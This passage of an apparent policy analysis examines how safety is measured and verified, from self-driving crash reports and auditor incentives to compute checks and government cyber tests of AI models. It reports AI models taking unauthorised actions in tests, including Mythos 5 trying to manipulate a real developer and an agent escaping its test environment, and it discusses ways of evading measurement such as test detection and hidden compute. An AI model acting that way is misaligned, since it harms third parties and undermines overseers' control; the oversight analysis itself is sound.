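A company could also stay out of California's reports if its system was classified below Level 3 on the industry's automation scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, a person must supervise the software constantly. Tesla logged no autonomous test miles on California's public roads from 2020 to 2025, according to EVXL's *Tesla vs. Waymo* (2026), which cites a Reuters investigation. CBT News reports that Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area uses human drivers with driver-assistance software. Those drivers' takeovers from the software therefore did not count as disengagements.

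### What California requires now

The DMV announced its replacement rules on 28 April 2026, in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company's duties depend on its permit and on whether the car needs a driver, as the law firm Covington (2026) explains. The main measures are:

- takeovers in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the software from driving reliably;
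- cases in which a driverless car becomes immobilised;
- hard braking in tests, when a car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while slowing by more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more;
- crashes and miles driven.

Companies must report some of these for commercial services too, which the disengagement reports left out.

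The braking rule requires little judgment from the company, since any engineer with the car's speed log would get the same answer. But the DMV added the 35 mph minimum after comments on its draft, partly to avoid reports of harmless braking, and this excludes most residential streets, where California's usual limit is 25 mph. A low count isn't always good either, because braking hard is sometimes the safest response. A company that made its cars brake more gently to reduce the count could make them more dangerous.

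The system-failure rule is much closer to the one it replaced. Companies argued that many disengagements were routine and had little to do with safety, and the DMV agreed. The companies were probably right, but each must still decide whether a driver took over because of a malfunction or out of caution. If the company with 500 takeovers attributed only 20 to malfunctions, the DMV would not learn about the other 480 under this rule. The DMV can demand more information about an incident only if it knows the incident happened.

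### Federal crash reports

People can agree more easily on whether a crash happened than on whether a takeover was necessary. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers self-driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't avoid a report by having the software hand over control just before impact.

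Deaths, hospital treatment, airbag deployments and collisions with pedestrians or cyclists trigger a report. These thresholds are much lower than most in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. An amended order took effect on 16 June 2025 and significantly eased some of the reporting duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

| | Before | Since June 2025 |
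|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day, with an update after ten | Five days |
| Driver-assistance crash whose only trigger is that a vehicle needs towing | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Minor crash of a self-driving car | Reportable monthly | Reportable monthly if property damage is likely to exceed $1,000 |

The $1,000 threshold requires estimating the damage, often before anyone has repaired the car. It also means crash counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

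Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Tesla withheld the written accounts of its first robotaxi crashes in Austin, so the public could learn that a crash had happened but not how. Waymo generally leaves its accounts public.

According to a paper from the California State Assembly, self-driving companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in 12 months. A crash rate can't be calculated from these reports alone, because the federal order does not require companies to report their mileage. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but that its crash rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

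NHTSA warns that companies have sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as self-driving ones, and vice versa. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send it crash data will also report more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints. The reports are useful for finding crashes to investigate, but they are a poor basis for ranking manufacturers.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise told NHTSA about the collision but left the dragging out of its written reports, although its staff knew about it.

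Cruise reported this crash but left out the most damaging fact, the dragging. A more precise definition of a reportable crash would not have prevented this omission. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and then asked Cruise for the full video.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal case, in which it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise more than the $2.1 million in penalties. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

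### Tesla's and Waymo's safety claims

Tesla and Waymo both publish figures showing that their technology is several times safer than human drivers, but the companies count different crashes and compare themselves with different groups.

| | Tesla's miles per crash | Waymo's crash-rate studies |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, with the software on in the five seconds before impact | Crashes reported to NHTSA, grouped by outcome, such as any injury, airbag deployment or serious injury |
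| Denominator | Miles with the software on and a person supervising | Miles with no human driver |
| Comparison group | The average American vehicle | Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates |

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with its Autopilot software on, and compared this with one per 702,000 miles for American vehicles in general. This ninefold difference overstates Autopilot's safety benefit, partly because the average American vehicle is older than the average Tesla and less likely to have automatic emergency braking. Teslas with Autopilot off crashed once every 993,000 miles, which reduces the advantage to 6.4 times. That still overstates the benefit, because people use Autopilot largely on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. The Autopilot figure also reflects the driver's skill at stepping in when the software makes a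 mistake.

Tesla says that its more advanced software, Full Self-Driving, has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter post critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) argues that crashes are growing faster than miles driven. From January to September, crashes with airbag deployments rose 186% from a year earlier to 414 off the highway, and 160% to 536 on the highway.

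Tesla's customers are using the software more in cities, and the share of miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. This shift probably explains little of the decline that Motorhead describes. Even if crashes were four times as frequent per mile off the highway, it would raise the overall crash rate by only about 9%.

Waymo makes a fairer comparison, because it compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. It also publishes its crashes and mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. But its own researchers choose how to estimate the human crash rate. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards.

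If police record 100 injury crashes and miss 32% of the total, the real number is about 147. If Waymo's cars have 30 injury crashes over the same distance, that is 70% fewer than the police figure and about 80% fewer than the adjusted one. The adjustment is reasonable because Waymo's sensors detect crashes that a human driver might not report, but it relies on a national estimate that may not fit every city.

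In September 2026 Waymo claimed that its cars were involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

### Checking the claims against insurance data

Insurance claims offer a useful check because people seeking money from Waymo decide whether to file them. In December 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re published a study of claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Based on Swiss Re's data, human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance, so Waymo's totals were 88% and 92% lower.

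The second result is uncertain because there were only two injury claims. If the human figure is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 72% to 99%. Even the low end is a large improvement. The study is also limited because Waymo's staff helped write it and because liability claims largely leave out crashes for which nobody blames Waymo.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, published a comparison made without Waymo's involvement. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 Waymo crashes, which puts the reduction between about 60% and 76% if chance variation in Waymo's crash count is the only uncertainty. The result does not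 contradict Waymo's 95% figure, because the IIHS figure includes many less serious crashes.

Crash rates vary between cities, which the average does not show. The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) indicates that Austin did not fit the overall pattern. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reports that Phoenix has the lowest robotaxi crash rate of the major American cities. A company's overall rate could therefore change simply because it expanded faster in one city than in another.

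Critics also question whether crash data for human drivers and self-driving cars are comparable. Hughes (2026) argues in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that the data for human drivers are easy to get, while the equivalent data for self-driving cars are much harder to sort through. According to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, the IIHS itself considers the results promising but narrow.

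Washington adds that NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, wants better data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently from human-driven ones. Repair costs matter because a robotaxi that crashes less often than an ordinary car could still cost more to insure if its sensors are expensive to replace.

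## Measurement by outsiders: compute checks and government tests

In 2014 a West Virginia University team found that Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted far more on American roads than in the official test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, had paid the university to test three diesels and expected the cars to do well. Gregory Thompson, Daniel Carder and colleagues put portable analysers in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and sampled the exhaust while driving five routes in California, including city streets, highways and hills.

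The American limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, was 0.07 grams per mile. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that much and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the analyser was probably working and a diesel could probably comply. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers at a California government laboratory.

Regulators spent more than a year pressing Volkswagen for an explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that software in the cars detected the official test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

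The government laboratory was also independent of Volkswagen, so independence alone was not enough to catch the fraud. Volkswagen's engineers knew the official test in advance and could program a car to recognise it, but they had no control over the portable analyser or where the researchers used it. The researchers also didn't need Volkswagen's permission, since anyone can get a Jetta. Outsiders who want to test an unreleased AI model, or measure the computing that went into it, usually have to ask the developer.

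### Estimating compute from public facts

Epoch AI keeps a public database of training compute. It mostly uses the two formulas that the EU lets companies use, with whatever figures it can find. Meta, for example, reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure.

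Many developers publish neither number. Epoch AI then has to work from clues such as the size of a company's data centre, the length of a training run, or the benchmark scores of models whose compute is known. It gives each entry a confidence grade, which corresponds to a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Epoch AI's grade | Size of the error | Range for an estimate of 2 × 10^25 | Lowest estimate whose whole range is above the EU threshold |
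|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 30 | 6.7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |

Even when a "confident" estimate is twice the EU threshold, the model could be below it. Officials can use such estimates to decide which companies to question, but not to disprove a company's report of 9.6 × 10^24. The estimates are also least accurate for the most secretive companies, the ones outsiders would most like to check.

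A cloud provider's bills can give firmer evidence. At the peak speed the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, a chip would need about 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP. If a company rented fewer chip-hours than that for a run, the run stayed below the threshold, whatever utilisation the company reports. The earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 32 days used 7.7 million chip-hours, so its bill would not show whether the run crossed the threshold. An inspector would also have to know how precise the company's arithmetic was, because chips work faster at lower precision.

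*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI computing through hardware and rated billing records as usable today. But these records cover one cloud provider at a time and leave out companies that train in their own data centres. Software that recognises AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy in tests, though nobody has systematically tested it against a company trying to disguise its work.

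### Counters built into the chips

A counter on the chip would be the closest thing to Volkswagen's portable analyser. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small "guarantee processor" to monitor what an AI chip does, inside an enclosure that protects it from tampering. A check based on this design could work as follows:

1. The guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs.
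2. At regular intervals, it writes a record with the count, the time, the chip's identity and a code for the job. It signs the record with a secret key that never leaves the enclosure.
3. The company collects the records from every chip that worked on a model and adds up the counts. Each record covers one chip and one period, so nobody can count the same work twice.
4. An inspector checks the signatures against a register of chips, looks for chips or periods with no record, and compares the total with the one the company reported.

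The inspector would not need to see the model or its training data. Valid signatures would prove that the registered chips did the recorded amount of work and that nobody had altered the records. A company could still hide a training run by using unregistered chips.

The counter also would not settle disputes about the counting rule. In the earlier example, it would record 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, while the company could properly report 9.6 × 10^24 by leaving out repeated calculations. The inspector would then have to work out which operations were repeats.

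No regulator uses such counters yet. H100 chips already count their operations, but those counters were designed to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a company that wants to cheat. Secure versions still need years of engineering, and the chips already in data centres would stay in use for years after that. The secure versions would take up little space on the chip. One proposal calls for 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, which would add only about 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors.

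Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced models. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the counters would cover the leading developers' training some time between late 2030 and late 2034. Companies could move faster by fitting a new network card to existing chips or updating the chips' built-in software, but an attacker could get around these alternatives more easily.

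Ansari argues that the hardware only needs to show evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, and doesn't have to be tamper-proof. This standard seems sensible for domestic law, because a company with offices and bank accounts has a lot to lose if an inspector finds a broken seal.

Ansari finds that rules in the EU, the United States and Britain currently rely on self-reported compute, and that none of the three has an independent technical way to check it. The finding fits the EU best. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the American order that Ansari examined, though the state laws that followed also leave companies to count their own compute. Britain has no compute threshold and instead tests models by agreement with their developers.

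### A British test of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before and after release. Its hardest test of hacking ability, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network, unlike the one in an earlier test, had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that staff built Zero Energy with a security firm and that the National Cyber Security Centre, another government body, reviewed the design.

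The institute ran three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off and no human help.

| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. At 95% confidence, its true success rate is at least about 74%, so there is little doubt that it can usually do this. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits that the institute acknowledges. No security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

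The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Irregular's results in September had left some doubt about the rating for GPT-6 Astra, so the institute's test added information. But the institute measured the models against OpenAI's definition of Critical, so OpenAI still controlled the threshold. An outside test would matter more if a developer had rated its model too low, but OpenAI had already chosen its highest rating.

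### American tests, with and without permission

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2025, the department gave it that name and directed it to make voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluate risks to national security such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign models.

In September 2025 CAISI published a report comparing American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI could test them without permission, much as the West Virginia researchers could test a Jetta.

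However, CAISI was not neutral. Its department promotes American AI, and its staff chose the tests and the American models for the comparison. The 94% figure could still be right, and others can check it by downloading the same models, which they couldn't do if only the developer held them.

### What still depends on the developer

A government can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides the right version early enough. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI said it tightened the safeguards before launch. This was reasonable because the institute was measuring what the model could do rather than how well the public product was protected. But a developer could in principle send testers one model and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. Testers could rule this out only if the developer gave them a way to confirm that the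 released model has the same weights as the one they tested.

Only the developer can switch off the safeguards of a model whose weights it keeps private. If testers get the public version, its refusals may hide what the model can do. But a test without safeguards overstates what an ordinary customer could achieve, so a regulator needs both kinds of test.

The timing and length of a test also matter. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the system card on 17 November. The institute published its results on 1 December, two weeks after the model became available. As with OpenAI's browser test, a tight time limit could have hidden the result, since at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successful runs took 42.6 hours or more.

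### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times, which said no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access, and Anthropic gave no public reason for the decision. British officials feared that American AI companies more widely would turn protectionist.

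One possible explanation is that Anthropic wanted to avoid another dispute with the American government, which in June had temporarily restricted exports of its previous models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, cutting off foreign users. No public evidence establishes this. The British government said it was still working with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

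Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, American tests were not a full substitute for British ones. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued more broadly that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory.

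One withheld model doesn't amount to a policy, and Martino Lena notes that a few days later Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators embedded in it. But when testing is voluntary, even a developer on good terms with its testers can refuse a test because it expects a bad result. The public would then know only that the test was missing, and couldn't tell whether the reason was a diplomatic quarrel or a dangerous model.

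### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The EU has gone further than Britain by making access a legal duty. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, request access to the models, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them, including for refusing access alone. Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to evaluate a model if documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the source code as well as the model.

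These powers address the access problem that Mythos exposed. Access was still voluntary in the months before August, and The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get it for some advanced models, including Mythos. A Commission spokesperson told reporters that once the powers took effect, officials would make sure they got access to Mythos if they needed it, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it still did not have Mythos 5.1.

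Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. His first claim is too strong, because the Commission's own list of powers includes requesting that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But he is right that the office would have to rely on fines to enforce such a request, and a company that had already made billions from a model might decide to pay them.

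The Commission has used its powers cautiously. It prefers private discussions with developers about their practices, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and uses formal powers when these are not enough. It took its first formal step in August with the round of information requests. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests mostly concerned safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients.

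By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over models that had hacked other organisations during testing, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December and that formal proceedings could begin that month. The known uses of the powers have so far been requests for information, which add to the company's own account but don't produce a measurement, as an evaluation under Article 92 would.

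The Commission can also get information without the developer's cooperation. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on their models. Staff could use the whistleblower channel to report a training run that their employer had left out of its compute total, an omission that no outside estimate would reveal.

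### Does the law reach internal research?

If the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market covers all of a developer's internal work, the Commission can't evaluate the most capable models until the company decides to sell them. Under that reading, it couldn't evaluate the internal model involved in the Hugging Face hack.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its test environment and starts acting in the real world. That is a strong argument about what the law should achieve, but the text supports it less well. The act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and an agent that escapes by accident doesn't easily fit that definition.

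The Commission has suggested another route. It told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. This approach is easiest to apply when a company already uses the model in its business, for example to write the code for its products, and harder when the model has only been tested. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, said that case-by-case decisions do not give enough legal certainty and that the EU would need to update the act if the exemption turned out to be broad.

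Lagodinsky's point about certainty matters especially for measurement. A developer that doubts the Commission's authority over an internal model can contest a request for access in court, and may have replaced the model with a stronger one by the time judges decide. Martino Lena mentions another way to get access, Hungary's proposal to put EU safety teams inside the leading labs. Such teams could see models early, but they would need the same clear legal basis.

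### Cost, secrecy and escapes during outside tests

Twelve runs of the Zero Energy test at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000, but the test took five months to build and stayed difficult for much less time than the institute had expected. Each new generation of models may require another network of this kind, designed by specialists who could earn far more at the companies whose models they test.

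The Commission has limited staff for such work. Before its powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. They have to cover every risk in the EU's code, from biological weapons to manipulation, for developers around the world. This is a good reason to concentrate evaluations on a few models and to use the compute threshold to help choose them.

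Some secrecy is necessary, because a developer could train a model on a published test, and full details of a successful attack could help criminals. But secrecy also keeps the public from checking the regulator. The Commission does not disclose what it learns in its dialogues, so outsiders can't tell whether a few quiet months mean companies are complying or officials are being patient.

Testing can also be dangerous, especially with the safeguards off. Between 25 and 28 July, the AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of seven models on two simulated networks. It found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the tests, or about 8%, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In one case, Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real software developer. If every test carried the same 8% risk, a set of 12 would have about a 64% chance of at least one test with an unauthorised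 action.

The institute responded by restricting when models could reach the internet and adding live monitoring to block them, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It kept the internet off throughout the Zero Energy test. Still, each organisation that receives an unrestricted model is another place from which the model could escape or be stolen. Developers can fairly ask testers to meet strict security standards before giving them a model, but they could also use that demand as an excuse for delay. A regulator could prevent this by publishing the standards and having someone other than the developer certify the testers.

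### When outsiders measure badly

Independent measurements can be poor. Independent journalists ranked self-driving companies by their disengagements, but the rankings meant little. Officials who tried to detect hidden training runs from electricity use might do no better. Ansari found no published study of how often this method would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

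The AI Security Institute made an error in setting up the Zero Energy test, which gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. The models still had no passwords, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who has already got inside. The test therefore measures their ability to move through a network better than their ability to break in. The institute disclosed the error, and the next version of the test will measure the two abilities separately.

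The error made little practical difference, because OpenAI had already given the model its highest rating and had no reason to object. A company that stood to lose a product launch over such a result would object, and might be right. If a law attaches consequences to government tests, the developer needs a chance to examine the set-up and challenge the findings before the consequences take effect. Officials need a deadline for answering, so that developers can't use challenges to postpone the result.

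## Auditors: who chooses them, who pays and what they check

An auditor checks a company's claims and conduct against a stated standard and reports the result, whereas a government tester measures what a model can do. An audit achieves little if the auditor has a reason to please the company, even when the standard is good. If the standard is weak, even an honest audit can give false reassurance.

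### The company's standard or someone else's

In nineteenth-century Chicago, the grain that arrived by wagon varied in quality, so every buyer had to inspect the load. The Chicago Board of Trade then defined grades, which farmers could not do themselves, and had the grain inspected against them, as Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) recall in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*

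An AI developer can do something close to that. The Illinois General Assembly's act requires large developers to describe, in their frameworks, the thresholds they use to identify dangerous models. The developer picks the thresholds, and the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own framework.

Suppose a company's framework treats a model as dangerous if it can take over at least nine of ten practice networks, each within an hour. The company's new model takes over all ten but needs about three hours per network. The company records this accurately and adds no safeguards. The auditor correctly finds that the company followed its framework. If an official standard had allowed 24 hours per network, an auditor reading the same logs would have found that the model was dangerous and lacked the required safeguards.

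An audit against the company's own standard can still reveal that the company skipped a test, altered a score or released a model without the approval its framework requires. It can therefore catch false reports and some generous readings of a rule, but it does not correct a lenient threshold.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, takes air and water samples, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

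The rules included sensible safeguards. The regulator certified auditors and could remove those who filed false reports, and no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 ($800) to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

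Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
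- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900).
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

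Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also took readings at a sample of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking too good. They put 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the engineers found only 19% in that range.

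Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the cut is about 16 to 31 points, so the effect was large even at the low end.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant had neither chosen nor paid it. The improvement therefore did not come from using better auditors. Higher profits are also an unlikely explanation, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

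The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for serious violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

### How far the result carries over to AI

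The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have separate, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depended on one another. For example, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeated readings would do less good if auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency. A legislature that copied only the random assignment might therefore get much less than an 80% improvement. The researchers also warn that the result may not apply to other industries.

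Some claims by AI developers are matters of fact that a second auditor can check, such as how many chips a training run used or whether a test took place on a given date. The second auditor could check a fifth of these claims at modest cost. If the first auditor had falsified ten of them, and each claim had an independent one-in-five chance of being checked, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, because they have no measurement to compare.

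Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms, which were more or less interchangeable. Few organisations can audit an advanced AI developer, and each would need months to learn how a company works. A lottery among so few might send the only team that understands biological weapons to a company whose main risk is hacking.

Who pays the auditor matters more, however, when there are so few developers. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study of credit ratings by Strobl and Xia, which compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. An audit firm with three AI developers as clients could lose a third of its income by offending one of them.

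### Illinois's yearly audit

An Illinois act will require large developers to have a yearly audit from 2028, and each developer will hire and pay its own auditor. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The fee rule stops developers from openly buying a favorable report, but they can still replace an auditor they find too strict, and auditors will know that. Unlike the old Gujarat system, the act does not certify auditors or limit how long one can serve the same company.

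The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable when a leaked document could help someone steal a model, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to document a finding that the company disputes.

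*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the act. The act's wording is narrower. It requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which deals with frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements, while the duty to report critical safety incidents is in the next section. An auditor could examine the company's process for identifying incidents, since the framework must describe one. But the act does not clearly require the auditor to decide whether the company should have reported a particular event, which is the decision that matters in a case like the Hugging Face hack.

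The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor must also explain the audit's methods, name the people involved and list any conflicts of interest they have. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

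Officials can ask to see the report, but the act gives them access "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted copies that officials hold from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to have some. If the company can redact the most important finding from the state's copy as well as the public's, the audit is much less useful to a regulator. A clearer law would give officials the full text.

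A developer that fails to have the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Levi and colleagues. For the smallest company the rule covers, with annual revenue just over $500 million, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. Losing electricity was a much stronger incentive for a factory in Gujarat.

### The White House Joint Commitment

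On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

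The board committee is a good idea, because managers under pressure to release a model can ignore a warning from their own staff. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions a New York Times report that this happened at OpenAI months before the Hugging Face hack. If auditors report to directors who don't run the company, a warning has another way to reach someone with authority.

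The agreement is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. In December the administration and the companies agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

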